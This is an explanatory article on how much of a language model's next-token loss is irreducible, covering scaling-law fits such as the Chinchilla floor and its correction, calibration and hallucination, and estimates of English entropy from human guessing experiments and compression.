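# How much of language model error is irreducible, and what that means for forecasting hallucination

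## What next-token loss measures and what part of it no model can remove

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write, it draws one piece according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of existing text and adjust it to give higher probability to the pieces that actually came next. They do this to lower the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the text.

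No model can remove all next-token loss, because the beginning of a text does not fully determine how it continues. Researchers disagree about how large the irreducible part is and what, if anything, it has to do with hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods.

### From probabilities to loss

The pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters on English web pages, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025).

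Next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy, is a model's average penalty per token over a long test text. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over OLMo's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.5.

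Suppose writers follow the words "She opened the" with "door" 70% of the time and "window" the other 30%. Three models each predict this next word many times.

| Model's probabilities (door / window) | Loss | Entropy of the text | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.935 | 0.611 | 0.324 |

The model with the right probabilities still has a loss of 0.611, and no other probabilities give a lower one. The overconfident model has the highest loss, higher even than the model that splits its probability evenly, because in three cases out of ten it incurs a large loss on a token to which it gave only a 5% probability.

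The general rule takes two lines. Write p(y) for the true probability of continuation y and q(y) for the model's. The expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) gives

loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text at this point, which depends only on how people write and not on the model's probabilities. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and the divergence is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) imagine an omniscient predictor that fully knows the process that generates the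 data. Its loss is still above zero because it knows the probability of each possible next token but not which one will occur.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates the kind of error that makes up the divergence. Take the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and ask who feared violence. Any adult reader is certain that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and all of it is excess. The same even split on a fair coin flip would also give a loss of 0.69, but all of it would be entropy. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a word is entropy without using human judgement of the text. That is why every estimate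 of the entropy of text is indirect, and why the estimates can disagree.

### Nats, bits and bytes

Loss computed with natural logarithms is in nats, and loss computed with base-2 logarithms is in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A compression program that uses a model's predictions can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, and this number is called the code length. No model beats the perfect predictor on average, so the average code length is an upper bound on the entropy.

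Loss per token is hard to compare because tokenizers split text differently, so researchers usually convert it to bits per byte. An ordinary English character takes up one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion: divide the loss in nats by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), then multiply by the number of tokens per byte. A loss of 2.00 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, or 0.60 bits per byte on web text with 4.79 characters per token. On the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus, where the same tokenizer averages only 3.93 characters per token, the same loss per token would be 0.73 bits per byte, which means the poetry is a good deal less predictable.

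Bits per byte has its own bias, since a model's score depends partly on its tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token equal probability. A fair measure should have ranked them all the same, since none had learned anything, but bits per byte favoured a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text. Two published tokenizers with equally large vocabularies differed by 0.88 bits per byte. A small difference between models with different tokenizers may therefore come partly from the tokenizers. The measure is still valid for defining a floor, because only the true distribution gets the best score and identical predictions get identical scores. The bias therefore affects the scores of imperfect models and not the entropy per byte, which depends only on the text.

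### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the resources that went into a model. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants estimated by the fit. The term A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The term B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite sample of text for a limited number of steps. E, called the irreducible loss or the floor, is the loss that remains as both N and D grow without limit, and it is 1.69 nats per token in this fit.

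The fitted exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Increasing the parameters tenfold therefore divides the size term by about 2.2, and increasing the data tenfold divides the data term by about 1.9, while E stays the same.

The derivation of the formula compares three predictors: the ideal one, the best possible model of size N, and the model that training actually produces. The trained model's loss equals the ideal predictor's loss, plus the gap between the ideal predictor and the best model of size N, plus the gap between that model and the trained one. This is true by definition, but the derivation then assumes that each gap follows a power law. Theory about simpler networks and about the training procedure suggested exponents of about one half, but the fitted exponents were lower. Jeon and Van Roy call this derivation informal and somewhat speculative. They prove a bound with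 the same two kinds of error, but for artificial data from a simple two-layer network, which is very different from English text.

So treating the constant in the fitted curve as the entropy of text needs an argument. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) stated the premise that a transformer (the standard design for language models) could match the true distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size. Their curves for images and video bent towards a constant, but their curve for language did not bend at all, and they wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

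### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Writers use the word for at least three quantities, and a good deal of the disagreement about the floor comes from sliding between them.

One is the entropy of text given a context of fixed length. On average, extra context either lowers this entropy or leaves it unchanged. The murderer's name in a detective novel is hard to predict from the previous sentence alone and much easier to predict from the previous two hundred pages. Claude Shannon thought that the gain levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues measured the code lengths of four language models on web pages and found them still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. Poems had markedly longer codes per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their code lengths seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from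 the poems themselves or from how much poetry the models had trained on.

The fall in loss with longer context does not seem to be specific to particular models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) compared several classes of model and found that, with more training data, their curves of loss against context length converged on the same limit. The entropy of text therefore has a definite value only once the text and the amount of context are specified. Hoffmann and colleagues defined their ideal predictor with a maximum sequence length, so even in theory their E is the minimum loss for one mixture of documents and one maximum context length.

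Irreducible loss can also mean the limit that a particular training recipe approaches. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) held the training data at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. Their first recipe trained single models of increasing size, with a strong penalty on large parameter values to stop them from memorising the data. The fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats per token. Their second recipe separately trained several models of 300 million parameters and combined their predictions. Its curve levelled off at 3.34, or at 3.27 after they retuned the settings. Repeat runs moved these limits by at most 0.02. Combining just three of the smaller models gave a loss below 3.43, the first recipe's estimated limit for a single model of infinite size.

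Neither the training data nor the test text changed, so 3.43 was the lowest loss that one training method could reach with that data, not the entropy of the text. Hoffmann's E lets the data grow too, so the two numbers should not be compared. But the same doubt applies to E, because a fitted constant equals the entropy of text only if the training method would, in the limit, produce a perfect predictor.

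The last meaning is the uncertainty that would remain no matter what one knew. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the information missing from a prompt into two kinds. Some of it exists and somebody could supply it, such as a fact in a database, a patient's further test results, or the rest of a company's code. The rest has no settled value because the right output depends on taste or on the reader, as when choosing which image a poem should end on. Searching for documents and adding them to the prompt reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the first kind.

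The uncertainty that would remain given all knowledge can be no larger than the entropy given a limited context, because that context is only part of all knowledge. That entropy can be no larger than the limit of any recipe on the same text, because no recipe beats the perfect predictor. A fitted E estimates a recipe's limit by extrapolation, so it can be too high or too low. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to" the entropy of natural text, but later writers often drop the hedge. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that E corresponds to the entropy of natural text. This makes it easy to mistake E for a fact about what can be known.

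### Calibration, abstention and hallucination

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability come next. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 45 public models and found that correcting their probabilities after training lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. Models that have only been pretrained are already close to calibrated at the token level.

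Calibration doesn't make a model informative. A model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in English would be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic, and a model's even split over the councilmen and the demonstrators is an example. They call uncertainty in the world aleatoric, as with a coin that nobody has tossed yet, where no one can do better than an even split. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that for a calibrated model, the epistemic uncertainty equals the reducible loss and the aleatoric uncertainty equals the entropy, which is the other part of the loss.

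But the match holds relative to the context, so "in the world" should be read with some caution. If a document is about to report last night's football score, the score counts as aleatoric for a predictor that has only the document so far, even though anybody could look it up.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that the falsehoods are confident. Some researchers instead count any statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt, which could include a guess that happens to be true. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know, instead of guessing.

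*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same group (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples of errors that don't come from any uncertainty in the world. Asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though counting the letters in the question gives 1. If every page that mentions a birthday gives it correctly, the entropy of the date is zero, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over the year incurs 5.9 nats of avoidable loss.

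Hallucination is certain in a trivial sense. Language models commonly give every string of text, including false ones, some probability above zero, so a model that writes for long enough will eventually produce a falsehood, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The dispute is over how often this happens and whether anything forces the rate to be high.

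Next-token loss does not determine how often a model states falsehoods. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would state none, but its loss on ordinary text would be enormous. Many different programs pass the same tests, as Majumdar observes, so a model can be quite uncertain about the next token of a program and still write a correct program every time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which exactly matched a body of error-free text would make no errors, but its loss would still equal that text's entropy. They add that training such a model would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real training text also contains errors, and a model that matched it exactly would repeat them about as often as people make them.

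## The case for a positive floor found by fitting curves to training runs

If loss followed a pure power law, every tenfold increase in model size and data would lower it by the same percentage, whereas if it approached a positive constant, each increase would lower it by a smaller percentage than the last. To estimate this floor, researchers train many models of different sizes, check whether the loss curve bends on a log-log plot, and calculate the constant that the losses approach.

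### Early fits to images, video and text

The clearest early examples of loss curves levelling off came from data other than text. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, videos and computer-generated maths problems, and fitted a constant plus a power law to the loss for each. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was 3.12 nats per token when they plotted loss against model size and 3.13 when they plotted it against training compute. Both plots gave 2.64 at 16 by 16 pixels, and they gave 2.20 and 2.21 at 32 by 32. We would expect this agreement if the limit came from the images and not from the way the models were scaled up.

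The smallest images also allowed a test close to the limit. Each is 192 tokens long, so the constant is about 600 nats per image, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The power law still described this small remaining excess.

The maths problems gave a less consistent result, with a fitted floor of 0.28 against model size but 0.14 against compute. Henighan and colleagues suspected that this was a side effect of weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that they used only for maths. They also measured these losses on harder problems than the models had trained on, so neither number is necessarily an entropy.

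Their language curve had not yet flattened toward a floor, and an earlier scaling law for language, by Kaplan and colleagues, also had no constant term for irreducible error. But the largest language models on the plot had not been trained to convergence, so the lack of flattening was weak evidence against a floor.

### How the fit produces a value for E

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave the first widely used floor for text, 1.69 nats per token. The models behind it ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Comparing runs that differ mainly in model size or mainly in data shows how fast the size and data terms shrink. The loss that neither term explains is assigned to E, the floor.

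A computer program chooses all five constants (E, A, B and the two exponents) at once. For each trial set, it calculates the loss the formula predicts for every run and compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. Using logarithms makes a 1% error count the same at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4. Each error is then given a Huber penalty, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so that a few odd runs don't distort the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues switch from one to the other at 0.001, an error of about 0.1%.

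The program adjusts the constants to minimize the penalty. Because it can get stuck in a local minimum, the researchers run it from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values on a grid and keep the result with the smallest penalty.

No run in the grid had a loss as low as E, the estimated floor of 1.69. The scale on the published plot of losses starts at 2.00, so the estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

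### The correction from 1.69 to 1.82

The figure of 1.69 was probably too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. The original losses were not public, so they recovered them from the published plot, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colours limited the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with strangely high losses, all large models trained on very little data.

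Hoffmann and colleagues made two mistakes. They averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

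The original paper gave a suspiciously narrow error range, 0.454 to 0.455, for one quantity derived from the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, have since decoded the plot automatically and independently reproduced the correction to this range.

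The re-estimated floor is 1.82 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.03. Including the five outlier runs raises it to 1.89. The new constants are more credible than the old ones because they give an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches the original paper's two other methods and the ratio used to train its own large model, Chinchilla. The original formula gives about 70.

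The bend is easy to see in the new formula's predictions. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 2.53. Multiplying both numbers by ten lowers the predicted loss by 16%, to 2.13. Multiplying both by ten again lowers it by only 8%, to 1.96. If the formula has the right shape, the estimated floor is about sixty standard errors above zero.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into each version of the formula gives the following, in nats per token:

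| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 12.7% |
| Original, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 11.8% |
| Re-estimate | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 7.9% |

The versions give nearly the same total loss and size term. The data term is less than half as large in the re-estimate as in the printed original, and most of the difference has moved into the floor. So the correction barely changes Chinchilla's predicted loss, but it greatly reduces the improvement possible from more data. Many earlier results relied on the old constants and may need revising, according to *Chinchilla scaling*, Epoch AI's web page about the replication.

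### Later fits

Other researchers who fitted the same formula to the same runs got similar floors. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 217 of the recovered runs and tried several penalties. They estimated E at 1.83 with a Huber penalty, 1.89 with squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, and 1.91 with squared errors in the loss itself.

Changing the formula moves E much further. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, start from a defect in the usual one: as the training data shrinks to nothing, the predicted loss becomes infinite. In reality an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.4 nats. Their formula keeps the loss between E and this uninformed baseline, L₀:

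L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = A/N^a + B/T^b + C × N^c/D^d

T is the number of tokens the model sees in training, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct tokens. The last term of h represents overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. When h is very large, the loss approaches L₀. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, and without the overfitting term the formula reduces to the usual one.

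Bryant and Liu fitted this to five published sets of training runs: the Chinchilla runs and those from the teams of Muennighoff, Gadre, Porian and Li.

| Training runs | Text | Largest model (parameters) | Fitted E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | web, books, news, code | 16 billion | 1.46 nats per token |
| Muennighoff | web (C4), often repeated | 8.7 billion | 2.11 nats per token |
| Gadre | web (RefinedWeb) | 6.9 billion | 2.06 nats per token |
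| Porian | web (RefinedWeb) | 0.9 billion | 0.00 nats per token |
| Li | web, maths, code | 6.4 billion | 0.10 bits per character |

The low value of E for the Chinchilla runs is worth taking seriously because the new formula predicts better. When Bryant and Liu held out the tenth of those runs that used the most compute and predicted their losses from the rest, the typical error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the usual formula. E came out lower because the overfitting term acted as a second data term that shrinks very slowly. Over the range of data in the experiments, a slowly shrinking term looks much like a constant, so the same loss can be assigned to either that term or E, and the plausible range for E on these runs is wide, from 0.42 to 1.88.

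Gadre's and Porian's runs used the same collection of web pages, but the fit to Gadre's runs gives a floor of 2.06 and the fit to Porian's gives none. The tokenizers differed, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Porian's runs were too small to show a floor, because E is visible only when the model, the data and the training are all large, and Porian's largest model had under a billion parameters. The plausible range for E from those runs is 0 to 2.17, so they don't contradict a floor near 2.

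Li's runs are harder to dismiss because they are one of the largest and most uniform public sets. A floor of 0.10 bits per character is only about 0.3 nats per token, assuming four characters per token, as Bryant and Liu do. The training mixture included maths and code, which are more predictable than prose, but that probably can't explain the whole gap.

### Whether the constant belongs to the text

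The main objection to reading E as the entropy of text is that its value depends on the dataset and how the models were trained. Bryant and Liu say that each of their fits holds for only one family of models, one distribution of training text and one training recipe, and that all of these choices affect the constants.

The value of E depends on the text. About 45% of Chinchilla's training text came from one large collection of web pages and 30% from books, with most of the rest from news and other web pages. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the finished model's loss at 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.67 on general web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. A mixture with more code would almost certainly have had a lower E. These differences are consistent with a positive floor, but not with a single floor for all text.

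Filtering the training data causes more trouble. Suppose developers throw out garbled pages before training. If they also measure the loss on filtered text, E falls, because that text is more predictable than the unfiltered kind. If they go on measuring it on unfiltered text, the entropy of the test text hasn't changed, but the model is now learning from a different distribution. With unlimited size and data it would learn that distribution perfectly, and its loss would approach

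entropy of the test text + divergence between the test text and the training text

The second part is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, with the training text's probabilities in place of the model's. Scaling does not remove it, so in this case the constant is higher than the entropy. The same reasoning applies to rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites web pages in a cleaner style for other models to train on. A low loss on the rewritten pages is weak evidence about the entropy of the originals.

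Better data can also change the terms that shrink. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding from the Chinese company DeepSeek that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better, as one would expect if good data makes the data term smaller. Czech and colleagues list several later versions of the scaling law that add terms for data quality and the mixture of sources.

The best evidence on training recipes comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained models on 200 million tokens. Under a standard recipe with the usual weight decay, repeating the data more or adding parameters eventually made the loss worse, and it got no lower than 3.75 nats per token. Their estimated limit of 3.43 for single models depended on raising the weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value. Combining models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, assuming both the number of models and their size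 grow without bound.

Even artificial text lowered the loss. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. The standard recipe's 3.75 is more than half a nat too high as an estimate of the entropy of web text.

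However, these limits are for a fixed amount of data, while E is the limit as data grows too. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to each recipe's best losses as the data grew. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the three recipes' limits were between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, a gap of 0.07, compared with 0.58 at 200 million tokens.

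This is what the entropy reading predicts, because any method that eventually learns the true distribution must reach the same loss. The three curves also fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. A better recipe therefore seems to shrink the data term by a constant factor and leave E unchanged. At 200 million tokens, the best recipe had about the same effect as training on five times as much data.

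These estimates are uncertain because each curve has three constants fitted to four points, most of which are themselves extrapolated limits, and Kim and colleagues expect the results to be noisy. With 1.6 billion tokens, the standard recipe would still be about 1.1 nats above its supposed limit, so most of the convergence lies outside the data. The range of 1.89 to 1.96 is close to the re-estimated Chinchilla floor, but some of that closeness may be luck because the text and training set-up were different.

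The three recipes also used the same kind of transformer, which processed at most 4,096 tokens at a time. If such models have a weakness that no amount of data or size would fix, all three limits would be too high by a similar amount and would still agree.

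## Estimates from people guessing the next letter and from compressing text

Two older methods estimate the entropy of text without fitting a curve to training runs. One measures how well people predict the next letter, and the other measures how far a computer can compress a long text.

### Guessing and betting

The first method is a guessing game that Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person reads the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next letter until they get it right, then moves on to the one after. Shannon used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

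The list of guess counts contains all the information in the text. Shannon imagined giving the list to the subject's twin, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", who would make the same guesses in the same order and so could recover every letter. The text and the list therefore have the same entropy, and the list is easier to study because most of its entries are ones.

The counts give an upper and a lower bound. Suppose a subject gets 80% of letters on the first guess and 20% on the second. Perhaps every letter was an 80/20 gamble, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses, half of which the subject won. That produces the same counts, but the average entropy is only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy always lies between two such extremes. If q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses,

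Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The passages came from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 of 100 letters on the first try, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

Shannon's experiment produced very little data. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that his wife was the only subject. Matt Mahoney recalculated the upper bound from the raw counts and got 1.24, or 1.43 after smoothing out the gaps between the rare high counts. The upper bound therefore depends quite a lot on how one treats the 20 letters she missed. The lower bound has a further weakness, because Shannon proved it only for an ideal guesser. He argued from rough calculations that the formula had enough slack to make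 up for human mistakes.

A correct first guess also counts the same whether the subject was 30% or 99% sure, so in 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had their subjects bet. At each letter, a subject divided all their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right one paid 27 for 1. According to Tune's lecture slides *Information Theory* (2013), the entropy estimate is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, minus the average growth of the capital per letter in base-2 logarithms. A subject who always spreads their money evenly never gains anything, so their estimate is 4.75 bits. If they always have half of it on the right letter, their capital grows by a factor of 13.5 each time and the estimate is 1 bit.

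Betting gives a single estimate instead of two bounds. Over a long text, the estimate approaches the entropy if the subject bets according to the true probabilities, and is higher if they don't. Ren and colleagues report estimates of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter from twelve people who bet on the Jefferson biography, and 1.26 and 1.30 from two who bet on a psychology book. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the pooled result for the biography as 1.25, slightly lower than the best individual estimate.

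Ren and colleagues also tried betting, but most of their subjects gave up before the end. The researchers instead ran Shannon's game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The chance of a correct first guess rose from under 20% with no context to nearly 80% with 100 characters. The upper bound on entropy with 70 characters of context was 1.41 bits per character.

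Small samples lower the estimate because they miss many of the rare, surprising letters. Random samples of 100 sessions from this data gave an average of 1.34 bits, compared with 1.41 for samples of 1,000. Shannon's experiment was also small, so his 1.3 is probably too low as an upper bound for his subject.

Ren and colleagues prefer a figure of 1.22 bits, which they got by keeping only the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context. They argue that careless players should not count because entropy concerns the best possible prediction. But choosing sessions by score also favours easy sentences and lucky guesses, and players could have looked the sentences up, so 1.41 bits is the safer upper bound.

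### Why any predictor is a compressor

Shannon's imaginary twin works like a decompression program. If two copies of a predictor make identical predictions, one can compress a text and the other can restore it. The standard method is arithmetic coding, which encodes the whole text as one number between 0 and 1.

For the text THE, a model might give T a probability of 1/4, then H 1/2, then E 1/2. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. In this example, T gets the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5. The encoder then divides that stretch among the possible second letters, and H gets the lower half, from 0.25 to 0.375. E gets the upper half of H's stretch, from 0.3125 up to 0.375. In binary, every number in this last stretch begins 0.0101, so the encoder stores the four digits 0101. The decoder uses the same model to divide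 the line in the same way and recovers T, H and E from those digits.

The last stretch has a length of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16, and −log₂(1/16) is 4 bits, which equals the model's total loss on the text. Other probabilities may require rounding. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) gives a formula by which this adds less than two bits to the whole text. Better predictions leave a longer final stretch, which takes fewer digits to identify. Like any code length, the result is an upper bound on the entropy, even if the predictor is crude.

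### How far the bound has fallen

Brown and colleagues predicted each word from the two words before it, using counts from 583 million words of text. They tested this on the Brown Corpus, about six million characters of prose first printed in 1961, and got an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character. The standard Unix compression program needed 4.43. Their alphabet had 95 characters instead of Shannon's 27, but capitals and spacing accounted for only 0.06 of the 1.75 bits. They called the idea behind their model "almost moronic" as linguistics and thought people probably predicted better. They hoped others would keep lowering the bound.

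General-purpose compressors start with no knowledge of English and learn from the text as they go, so they use fewer bits per character on longer texts. In *Information Theory and Power Laws for Language Models and Stochastic Processes*, Dębowski (2024) explains that some compressors, called "universal" codes, are guaranteed to eventually reach the entropy rate (the entropy per character in an endless text) of any source that meets certain conditions, chiefly that its statistics don't change over time. But the guarantee sets no limit on how long the text has to be. In *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, Schürmann and Grassberger report that estimates for written English converge particularly slowly and are too high for texts of finite length.

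To correct for this, Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited*, compressed collections of up to 7.8 gigabytes in six languages, fitted a curve to the code length per character as the text grew, and extrapolated. The curves levelled off above zero, at values about 20% smaller than without extrapolation. Ren and colleagues give the result for English as 1.32 bits per character.

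However, a limit found in this way may belong to the compressor and not to the language. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, ran three predictors on the same English news text and extrapolated each one to unlimited training data:

| Predictor | Lowest measured bits per character | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPM, a general-purpose compressor | 1.44 | 1.30 |
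| Counts of short letter sequences | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Recurrent neural network | 1.21 | 1.14 |

The compressor's extrapolated limit of 1.30 can't be the entropy of this text, because the neural network had already reached 1.21. A better predictor might likewise beat the network's own extrapolated limit. Part of the network's advantage came from using more context. It kept improving over several tens of characters, while the letter counts gained nothing from more than about ten. Extrapolating the network's context length as well gave 1.12, though Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii warn that this fit is sensitive to which data points are included. An extrapolated limit is only a forecast of where the upper bound set by measured code lengths will end up.

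Measured code lengths soon fell below the forecast. Ren and colleagues cite a transformer that achieved 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols, using several hundred characters of context. Chinchilla's loss on general web pages, 0.67 bits per byte, is about half of Shannon's upper bound. With 100 characters of context, the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested score between Shannon's two bounds, and they score lower with longer contexts.

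### People and models on the same text

For some years it was unclear whether people or models predicted text better. A widely cited comparison put perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) at about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3 (2020). *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people had only rated how human sentences looked. That study fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extrapolated far beyond them.

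Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in web pages. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Tokens are much harder to guess than letters, since most letters only finish a word that has already begun. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokenizers.

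The other experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so players saw two candidates, the true next token and one drawn from GPT-2 small, and said how likely each was to be the true one. If you know how many times as likely every token in the vocabulary is as the true token, you can add up these ratios and divide 1 by the total to get the true token's probability. Because the alternatives were drawn from GPT-2 small, a few comparisons were enough to estimate this sum. People's estimated loss was higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the guessing one because there were only 120 test tokens, players had to choose from 11 fixed percentages, and some found the scoring confusing. The experiment therefore partly measured how bad people are at stating probabilities.

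Shlegeris and colleagues explain why people who write better than GPT-2 can still be worse at predicting text. Predicting well requires weighing all the plausible continuations, whereas writing requires only one good one, and weighing them takes broad knowledge of names, formats and habits of style.

Once models predicted text better than people did, human experiments stopped giving the tightest upper bound on entropy. Shannon's lower bound is also unreliable when calculated from people's guesses, because his formula gives a higher number for a poor guesser than for an ideal one. The result could be above the true entropy, so a model that scored below 0.6 bits per character on similar text wouldn't contradict anything Shannon proved.

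### What upper bounds leave open

Upper bounds on the entropy of English have fallen for seventy years, but they don't show how far below them the entropy lies. An ordinary compressor needs about 3.3 bits for each digit of pi, however many digits it sees, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict every digit with a short program. If the code length for English stopped falling, predictors may have reached the entropy, or they may all lack the same piece of knowledge.

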